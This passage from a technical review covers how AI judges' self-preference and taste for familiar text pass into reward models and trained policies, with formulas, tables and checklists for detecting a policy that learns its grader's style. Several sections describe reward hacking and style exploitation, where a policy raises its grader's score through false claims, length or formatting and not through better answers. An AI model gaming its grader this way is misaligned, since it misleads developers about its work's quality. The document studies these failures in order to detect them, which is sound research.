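Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one under five base models 54% to 62% of the time. They didn't match these pairs on quality, so the whole excess over 50% could come from better answers being more probable. They attribute the result to human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and the Skywork data mixes human and AI labels.

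"Verbalized Sampling" explains typicality bias by mere exposure and processing fluency, but it measures probability, which is only loosely linked to ease of reading. If ease caused the preference, the base models that best predict reading times, often the smaller ones, should produce the probabilities that best match the labels. In the four extra datasets, however, the larger models' probabilities generally matched the labels more often. This fits better with larger models giving higher probability to good answers, though five models are too few to settle it. A more direct test would time labellers as they read and add reading time to the regression. If ease is the cause, the typicality weight α should then shrink.

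Whatever causes the bias, a better reward model won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the labels contain it.

### From a judge's verdicts to a reward model

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in 2022. They trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, so developers can collect far more of them.

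*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as any difference between the AI labeller's probability of preferring answer A to answer B and a person's. A reward model that fits the AI labels learns the AI labeller's probability. Suppose people choose A 45% of the time, while a judge that favours A's style chooses it 60% of the time. Training on human labels would make the reward model score A 0.20 lower than B, while training on the judge's labels would make it score A 0.41 higher. With nine AI labels for every human one, it would still score A 0.34 higher. The judge's preference is then in the reward model's weights, so it affects the score of every answer the policy writes, even though the judge is no longer used.

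The reward model can learn a judge's preference only if the text shows what the judge was responding to. Its input doesn't include authors' names, so it can learn a judge's preference for its own answers only through features such as phrasing and layout. Any other model that writes the same way will benefit too. Judges may also prefer certain kinds of content. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found in *OffsetBias* that judges tended to favour commonly known facts and idioms over answers that met the request precisely.

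An AI judge's labels can conflict with the principles it was told to follow. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma labelled pairs of answers guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), but a reward model fitted to Gemma's labels gave sycophancy a positive weight.

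### Preference leakage

A judge's taste can also reach another model through text that the judge wrote. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges tend to favour their own students, and they called this bias preference leakage. They distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

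- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had only been pretrained, to keep out the style of other chatbots. The trained copies then answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged those answers against one another.

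The leakage score compares the win rates that two teachers give to the same student:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) / (average of both teachers' win rates)

The score is the average excess for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini likewise gives its own student 60%, and the score is 20%. The scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

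| Teachers, who were also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Comparing how two teachers judge the same answers largely cancels out differences in quality, but also any preference the teachers share. The scores near zero therefore don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair to other models' students.

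Li and colleagues tested the other relationships with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Inheritance had almost as strong an effect as being the same model. When a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, the score was 19.3% with the original prompts and 22.3% with new ones. The score was 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 2.8% when they were older relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

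Preference leakage is hard to detect because companies rarely disclose their training data. When Li and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with other text, the leakage score rose with the teachers' share, with no clear threshold below which the data was safe. Judges also couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when they saw one answer, and 30% to 52% when they saw two. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore carry marks of their teacher that a judge can respond to without being able to identify the source, and a reward model could learn the same marks from the judge's labels.

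Style and layout seem to account for some of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. It fell to 9.8% when the model removed formatting instead, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. However, the same model did all the rewriting, which would make the answers more alike whatever it was trying to remove. Leakage was lowest on objective questions, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

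Li and colleagues also tested labels alone. They first trained a Mistral model on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose between two existing answers to every prompt, and copies of the model learned from one teacher's choices by direct preference optimization (DPO). The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students learned from the teachers' own text. This suggests that labels can pass on a judge's taste, though much more weakly than text does. The evidence is uncertain because the score was −2.7% when students only saw four of a teacher's answers in their prompt, so scores may vary by several points through chance, and 5.2% isn't clearly above that.

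### People and AI labelling the same answers

Comparing human and AI labels on the same pairs shows what the AI labeller adds. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did this with 10,000 pairs from a dataset called MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had labelled each pair. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which answer in a pair showed more of a given trait, and then calculated

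strength = κ × (share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait)

where κ is the agreement between the labels and the trait beyond chance. A strength of 0 means that the trait doesn't predict the labels, and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. These are four of the five traits on which the labellers differed most:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
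| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

People and GPT-4 Turbo reward the same traits, but GPT-4 Turbo rewards them more strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it may follow simpler rules. It may also be more consistent than people, since careless labels would weaken the link between every trait and human preferences. But carelessness should weaken all the links in roughly the same proportion. The non-experts' link is 97% as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's for verbosity but only 74% as strong for formal language, so GPT-4 Turbo seems to particularly favor formality.

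An AI judge's labels also depend on the labelling method. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B's labels matched human labels on 68% of pairs for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness when it compared the answers directly, and on 74% and 82% when it scored each answer separately. Reward models trained on these two sets of labels could therefore learn different preferences.

These studies compare labels, not the reward models trained on them. MultiPref could be used to train two reward models from the same base model on the same pairs, one with GPT-4 Turbo's labels and one with the experts', to test whether the small differences in labels lead to differences in scores.

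### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared trained reward models with people on five habits of chatbot writing: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit they took 100 questions and built controlled pairs in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer to add more of the habit, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else.
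3. It rewrote that version to take the habit out again.

They compared the second and third versions. Both had been through the rewriter, so any side effects of rewriting should be similar. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers, who knew the purpose of the study.

The four reward models were all trained on the Skywork preference data. They preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, the highest figure in the study, but people preferred it about as often, so this is not evidence that reward models overvalue structure. Bias is clearer for length, where the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%, and for jargon, where the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. People chose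 the flattering answer in about 50% of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and prompted judges in about 75% to 85%.

Averaged over the five habits, having more of a habit correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. People mildly disliked the habits overall, except for structure, which correlated positively with both sets of preferences.

To see whether the labels were responsible, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer was structured, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models may exaggerate small patterns in the labels. But the rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models doesn't show exaggeration by itself. A reward model that learned a 65.5% preference exactly would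 score a structured answer 0.64 higher than an equally good unstructured one. Counting which answer scores higher ignores the size of that difference, so the model would appear to prefer the structured answer every time.

Human taste doesn't explain all the labels either. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human, but the Skywork data includes a dataset by Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote the rejected answers to be attractive but wrong. All four reward models were trained on the same collection, so comparing them can't show the effect of different labels. The remedy that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried is better evidence that labels matter, because further training on pairs in which the answer with a given habit was rejected reduced the preference for that habit.

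A reward model may develop some preferences even without biased labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs, so the labels carried no information about quality. A reward model trained on them still ordered answers by length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so their results apply only to familiar style. Jargon may well be harder to predict than plain wording. If so, a reward model that scores jargon higher is rewarding a chatbot habit rather than low perplexity.

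### Where the chain is measured and where it is inferred

The evidence for the route from a judge's self-preference to a reward model's is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A judge favours its own text by more than quality explains | Measured for some judges and tasks |
| AI labels reward certain styles more strongly than human labels do | Measured on the same pairs by Findeis and colleagues |
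| A reward model learns an unwanted taste from AI labels | Measured for sycophancy in *From Constitutions to Control* |
| A model trained on a judge's labels alone gains favour with that judge | One small result, from Li and colleagues' DPO experiment |
| A reward model gives extra credit to answers by the judge that labelled its data | Inferred from the steps above |

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, so even the fourth step doesn't measure a reward model's scores. To test the last step, researchers could have GPT-4o and Gemini label the same pairs, including answers written by both, and then train two reward models from the same base model, one on each set of labels. If the reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels ranks new GPT-4o answers higher than the one trained on Gemini's labels does, it has learned GPT-4o's self-preference. Human labels on the same pairs would show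 how far each reward model's preferences differ from people's.

### Checking a preference dataset before training

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers can examine the data directly:

1. Record which model wrote each answer and who labelled each pair. Flag any judge that wrote some of the answers, or that is related to a model that did.
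2. Compare how often different labellers choose each model's answers in the same pairs. If a judge supports its own family more than people and unrelated judges do, its labels may pass that preference on.
3. For each feature of style, take the pairs in which only one answer has it and count how often labellers chose that answer. For length, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a point of comparison: a rule that prefers longer answers reproduces about 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, another preference dataset.
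4. Match pairs on correctness and estimate α with the base model that the reward model will use. Include length in the regression, and fit human and AI labels separately.
5. Have people relabel a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs. With 400 pairs, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction.
6. Estimate how each training pair affects a trial reward model's performance on a small set of trusted labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found that this can detect complex labeller biases.
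7. Train a second trial reward model from the same base on randomly swapped labels. If it shows a preference as strongly as the first one does, the labels probably aren't the source, and replacing them is unlikely to help.

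## How training amplifies a small preference for familiar text

If labellers choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that learns this preference scores the familiar answer 0.41 higher. A policy trained on those scores can write that answer much more than 60% of the time. The formula for the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy is equally likely to write either answer at first, a λ of 1 leads it to write the familiar one 60% of the time, matching the labels. With a λ of 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 in the labels become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes the familiar answer 98% of the time.

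*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this result for any split in the labels and concludes that training greatly overrepresents the majority's preference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues give a more extreme example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). At a λ of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a lead of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

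Training also carries over the starting model's bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that even with a λ of 1, the policy matches the labels only if both answers start out equally likely. If the familiar answer starts with a probability of 80% and the labels favour it 60 to 40, training raises that probability to 86%.

### Adding familiarity to the score

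To see what a preference for familiar text does across many answers, take Zhang and colleagues' formula for typicality bias and let the source of familiarity vary:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log f(y | x)

Here q is the answer's true quality and α is again the weight on familiarity. A *familiarity model*, f, takes the place of the base model, because a grader's taste may come from elsewhere. Its probabilities represent what the grader finds familiar. With this score, training looks for the policy π that maximises

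average of [ q(x, y) + α log f(y | x) − λ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) ]

The solution takes three steps:

1. Combine the logarithms. The bracket equals −λ log( π / (π_old × f^(α/λ) × e^(q/λ)) ).
2. Divide the product π_old × f^(α/λ) × e^(q/λ) by its total over all answers, Z(x), so that it becomes a set of probabilities, π_new. The bracket is now −λ log( π / π_new ) + λ log Z(x).
3. Take the average. The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first becomes −λ times the KL divergence between π and π_new, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π_new.

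Written out in full, it is

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × f(y | x)^(α/λ) × e^(q(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

If α is 0, equally good answers keep their starting proportions, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for every value of λ. Training with a grader that scores only quality therefore doesn't shift the policy toward one good answer over another equally good one, but training with a grader that also favors familiar text does.

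### Narrowing and movement towards the grader

Suppose three equally good answers, A, B and C, have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/λ is 2. If the familiarity model is the starting model itself, the formula cubes each probability and rescales the results. If the familiarity model belongs to a grader that assigns the answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the formula multiplies each starting probability by the square of the grader's probability and rescales the results.

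| | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Average surprise to the starting model | Average surprise to the grader's familiarity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Familiarity model is the starting model | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Familiarity model is the grader's | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 1.31 | 1.02 |

The effective number of answers is 1 divided by the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. In the first case it falls from 2.6 to 1.6 because the policy concentrates on what it already tended to write, which is called *narrowing*. In the second case the policy is as varied as before, but it now favours the answer the grader prefers over the one it originally favoured. Its answers have become harder for the starting model to predict and easier for the grader's familiarity model to predict.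 A developer who checked only for lost variety would miss this second change.

The ratio α/λ determines the size of both effects. If α stays the same and the penalty is ten times as heavy, α/λ is 0.2, and the probabilities of the three answers move only to 53%, 29% and 18%. Repeated training increases the narrowing. If developers use the narrowed policy as both the new starting model and the new familiarity model, and train again with α/λ at 2, the probability of answer A rises from 78% to 99%.

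Something similar happens when a model supplies its own reward, for example by counting an answer as correct if it matches the majority of its other answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that such methods sharpen the model's initial preferences, and that performance improves at first and then collapses. Training on a small dataset can prevent the collapse.

Which case applies to a real reward model depends on what kind of text is familiar to it. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base model's leanings, so the familiarity could come from there, or it could come from the style of the preference data, as Fein and colleagues suspected. A grader could also cause both effects if it favours typical text in general as well as a style of its own.

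### Length and unequal quality

The formula favours short answers because it uses the probability of the whole text. If each token has an average surprise of 0.7, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −70 and one of 200 tokens has −140. Even an α of 0.01 would give the shorter answer a lead of 0.7, so the policy should learn to write shorter answers. Many graders instead favour longer answers, as the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually did.

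A grader that responds to the average surprise per token has no such preference for short answers. The average log-probability is minus the logarithm of perplexity, so the familiarity factor becomes

( 1 / perplexity of y under f )^(α/λ)

The weight of 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues estimated from human ratings applies to this version. Halving an answer's perplexity would make the answer about 1.5 times as likely relative to an equally good one with a λ of 1, and 52 times as likely with a λ of 0.1.

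This version also predicts how far a policy's writing should shift overall. Suppose the average surprise of its answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and is unrelated to quality. Training then lowers the mean by (α/λ)σ² and leaves the spread unchanged. If σ is 0.2 nats per token, the mean drops by 0.02 nats when λ is 1 and by 0.23 nats when λ is 0.1. So the same human bias could be barely noticeable in one policy and obvious in another.

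The examples also assume equal quality, which real answers rarely have. Familiarity still matters when quality differs, because it changes how much better an unusual answer must be. After training, C is as likely as A when

q(C) − q(A) = λ log( π_old(A) / π_old(C) ) + α log( f(A) / f(C) )

GX-Chen and colleagues derived this condition without the familiarity term. They tested it in a simulation where the better of two answers started out less likely. They predicted that the policy would switch to the better answer once λ fell below about 0.132, and it switched when λ was between 0.15 and 0.10.

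For the three answers above, with a λ of 0.1 and an α of 0.2, C needs a quality lead of 0.09 to become as likely as A if the grader has no preference for familiar text. It needs a lead of 0.27 if the starting model is also the familiarity model. If the grader's preference favours C, C can be 0.09 worse than A and still be equally likely. Narrowing and movement towards the grader's preference can therefore both lower quality, as long as the loss is small compared with that preference.

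### Training with a weak penalty or none

Developers often leave out the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) argues that the formula is still a reasonable approximation, because training usually stops before the policy has moved far from the starting model.

But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising the average score. The penalty only counteracts this pressure. If the penalty is weak or absent, a policy may settle on one of several equally good answers even when α is 0. A loss of variety during reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the grader prefers familiar text.

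Nicolicioiu and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between a reward that treats all correct answers equally and a score that depends on the model's own probabilities. In the second method, called self-distillation, a copy of the model sees one correct answer and then scores the others by how much more probable they have become:

score(y) = log( π_old(y | x, correct answer) / π_old(y | x) )

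The correct answer shown is usually a common one, so answers that resemble it score higher than equally correct but unusual ones. In a simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, ordinary reinforcement learning kept both groups whenever there was a penalty, but self-distillation settled on one group however strong the penalty was.

They then trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes, some shorter than others. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved new problems. In one test, the researchers removed a connection that some routes needed, and the self-distilled models failed completely, apparently because they had learned only the easy routes. Self-distillation's score measures resemblance to a correct answer, so it isn't quite the familiarity term in the formula, but the experiment shows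 that training on this kind of score can remove good alternatives that an equal reward would keep.

### Stories become more predictable before preference training

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how training changed the writing of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the two model families whose judging they also studied. The model from each training stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then used the other family's base model, which shares no training with the writer, to measure how surprising the stories were. The last column gives their measure of familiarity within a family, which is negative when training made such stories more familiar.

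| Stage that wrote the stories | Surprise to the other family's base model | Final model's surprise minus base model's (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats per token | 0.434 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats per token | 0.243 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

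SFT, which trains the model to imitate example answers, lowers the perplexity of Zephyr's stories under the outside model from about 8.2 to 4.9. DPO, the first stage to use preferences, doesn't lower it further. A typicality bias in preference labels therefore can't have caused the drop directly, although whoever wrote or selected the example answers may have had similar tastes.

DPO made the stories more familiar to each family's final model, but this is weak evidence that it moved them towards a grader's taste. A model tends to find its own writing easy to predict, and Zephyr's final model is the DPO model that wrote the stories. OLMo-2's final model didn't write the DPO stories, but its developers trained it from the model that did, so the two are closely related. A better test would measure how surprising the stories are to the source of the preference labels.

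### Which stages reduce variety

Predictability and variety are different things, since a model can write many different stories that are all easy to predict. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in three versions of Olmo 3, a later model family. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

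| Version | Imitating examples (SFT) | Ranked pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model, which had already lost variety. It recovered some by training on examples from a wider range of sources, then lost much more during DPO. The choice of data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method. RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its variety.

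The formula predicts this for a reward that treats correct answers equally, but it doesn't fit every result. On school maths problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, even though the reward checked only correctness. Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the loss may be the collapse that *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes.

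Losing some of this variety was also an improvement, because base models give many different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

In creative writing, which has no wrong answers to remove, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct versions, although their vocabulary became more varied. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The stories were probably better, but a judge biased towards typical AI writing would also have preferred them.

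Preference training had a larger effect on poems by the Tulu 3 models. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of poems at 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. DPO nearly halved the remaining variety, as it might if the preference data rewarded typical text, but SFT caused the larger drop in percentage points.

### Why training doesn't always narrow a model

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared features such as setting and genre in stories by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that began "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger chat models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. In separate training runs, more SFT examples led to less variety.

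Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples could have the opposite effect. They trained four chat models on people's answers to surveys and calculated

collision ratio = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough human answers all four came close to 1. On programming problems, where the ratio measured how similar the programs were, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64. Some were therefore more varied than people, and training made them less varied.

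The two studies' results are consistent if SFT moves a model's outputs towards the variety of its training examples. Springer and colleagues used ordinary chat training data, which is less varied than what a base model can write, while the survey answers from thousands of people are more varied than what most of the chat models produced. Neither study trained a policy on a grader's scores, so they are better evidence about SFT than about the formula.

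Training examples can influence a model's fiction down to the names of its characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories by 20 models. Without measures to prevent repetition, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, roughly as if the model were choosing from 14 equally common names. Favourites included Elara and Elias. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

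### Policies that follow their grader

There is less evidence on whether training moves a policy towards its grader's preferences. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on scores from small judges built on Qwen3-1.7B, then had the much larger GPT-oss-120B grade the policies' outputs. All the policies eventually earned very high scores from the judges that trained them. GPT-oss-120B's scores became very low for policies trained by judges that gave verdicts without reasoning. Its scores for policies trained by reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less.

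The policies clearly moved towards whatever their judges rewarded, but the judges' preference for familiar text may have had little to do with it. A policy can also raise its score by making false claims or exploiting a judge's mistakes. If familiarity was responsible, the answers should have become easier to predict, more so for the training judge than for unrelated models.

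## Detecting a policy that has learned its grader's style

Training optimizes the grader's score, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that the answers are getting better. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, Qwen3-8B suggests jokes, GPT-4.1 scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A higher score may mean that the jokes are funnier, or it may be the result of *style exploitation*, in which the policy adopts features the grader scores highly without improving its answers. The sign of style exploitation is that the training grader's score keeps rising while independent measures of quality level off or fall.

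A policy can learn its grader's style even if the grader had a good record before training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain that a reward model may rely on a shortcut, such as length or an agreeable tone. It can then rank answers well on data like its training data, but much worse on data where the shortcut no longer correlates with quality. Training a policy tends to break that correlation, because the policy can learn to add the shortcut to any answer, good or bad.

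### Checking the policy as it trains

The check needs some preparation before training begins:

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts that the policy will never train on, some of them with checkable answers. Save the starting model's answers to all of them.
2. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and have each checkpoint answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
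3. Have the training grader compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, in both orders. If the grader is a reward model, count how often the checkpoint's answer scores higher.
4. Repeat the comparison with a grader from another model family that had no part in the training or the labelling.
5. Show the same pairs to people who don't know which model wrote which answer.
6. Record the length and format of the answers, how much several answers to one prompt differ, and their perplexity under the training grader and under an unrelated model.
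7. Read a sample of answers from every checkpoint, and a larger one after any sudden jump in the score.

Comparing every checkpoint with the same set of old answers puts all three kinds of grader on one scale, where each starts at 50%. A reward model no longer gives token probabilities, so the perplexities have to come from its base model. Perplexities should be computed over the same number of tokens in every answer, because later tokens are often easier to predict, which would make longer answers look more familiar.

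People should answer more than one question about each pair. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) paired ten winning entries from a flash-fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know the origin of the stories recognised GPT-4o's as kitschy, even when they liked them better. Asking only which story they preferred would not have revealed this.

Developers who combine several rewards should plot each one separately, because a fall in one can hide a suspicious rise in another. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a project that combined a reward for maths answers that a program could check with two rewards from GPT-4o, one for answering questions and one for declining unanswerable ones. Its developers noticed reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended task) as an anomaly in a series of runs meant for something else.

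The independent measure must also be able to rise. A widely cited paper claimed that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined one of its experiments, in which a policy answered questions about stories. The experimenters had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right, though it could still learn to sound persuasive. With a newer model and the bugs fixed, training instead appeared to greatly improve true performance.

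### Reading the scores

The figures below are invented. They show a policy's win rates against its own starting answers on 400 prompts, and the properties of its answers. The effective number of answers measures their variety, as in the worked example of narrowing.

| Training steps | Training grader | Second grader | People | Words per answer | Answers with lists | Effective number of answers | Perplexity under training grader | Perplexity under unrelated model |
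|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 210 | 30% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 63% | 61% | 60% | 220 | 33% | 5.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 76% | 68% | 61% | 260 | 47% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 600 | 87% | 72% | 55% | 310 | 64% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 800 | 93% | 74% | 47% | 350 | 78% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

In the first 200 steps, all three win rates rise and the style hardly changes, so the answers have probably improved. Over the next 200, the win rate rises by 13 points with the training grader and by 1 point with human graders. With 400 prompts, chance can change the difference between two checkpoints by about 7 points, so this gap is a reason to look closer rather than proof. By step 800, the win rate with human graders has fallen 14 points from its peak, while the rate with the training grader has kept rising. The developer should go back to step 200, since human graders saw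 no clear improvement after it.

The second grader alone would have been a weaker warning sign. Its win rate never falls, so without human judgments a developer might have concluded that training was still helping a little at step 800. Of the 46-point gap between the training grader and people, about 19 points separate the two AI graders and come from something peculiar to the training grader. The other 27 separate the second grader from people and come from tastes or mistakes that both AI graders share. This division is rough because win rates bunch together as they approach 100%.

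The answers' perplexity under the training grader falls from 4.0 to 2.4, a drop of 0.51 nats in average surprise per token, compared with 0.12 nats under the unrelated model. Most of the drop is therefore specific to the grader, as we would expect if the policy is moving towards text that is familiar to the grader. But the answers have also become longer and contain more lists, and the grader might be rewarding those features rather than familiarity.

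To test whether length and lists fully explain the grader's preference, the developer can limit the comparison to answers at step 800 that have no list and are about as long as the original ones. If the training grader still prefers them and people don't, something else is contributing. The developer can then sort these answers by how much their perplexity under the grader has fallen. If those with the largest fall win most often, familiarity is the most likely explanation. If perplexity makes no difference, the developer should look for mistakes in judging, such as false claims that the grader accepts. This requires a large test set, since only 88 of the 400 answers at step 800 have no list, and fewer still will match on length.

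### Models that grade their own answers

If self-preference can corrupt training, it should do so most easily when one model is both policy and grader. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them itself, and learns from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters this way. The tasks covered general knowledge, logical reasoning and safe answers to risky requests. GPT-5 independently assessed both the answers and the model's grading.

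They tracked what they call self-reward fidelity, which for pass/fail grades is the share of the model's current answers on which its own grade matches GPT-5's. To test how accurate the grades must be for the process to work, they randomly flipped some of Llama 3.1 8B's correct grades on the safety task. GPT-5 had passed 89.9% of the model's answers before training.

| Grades matching GPT-5's at the start | Change in the share of answers GPT-5 passed, after three rounds |
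|---|---|
| 84.8% (no grades flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Correcting some of the model's wrong grades instead raised the share of passed answers to 95.6%. A modest difference in grading accuracy thus determined whether the model improved or got worse.

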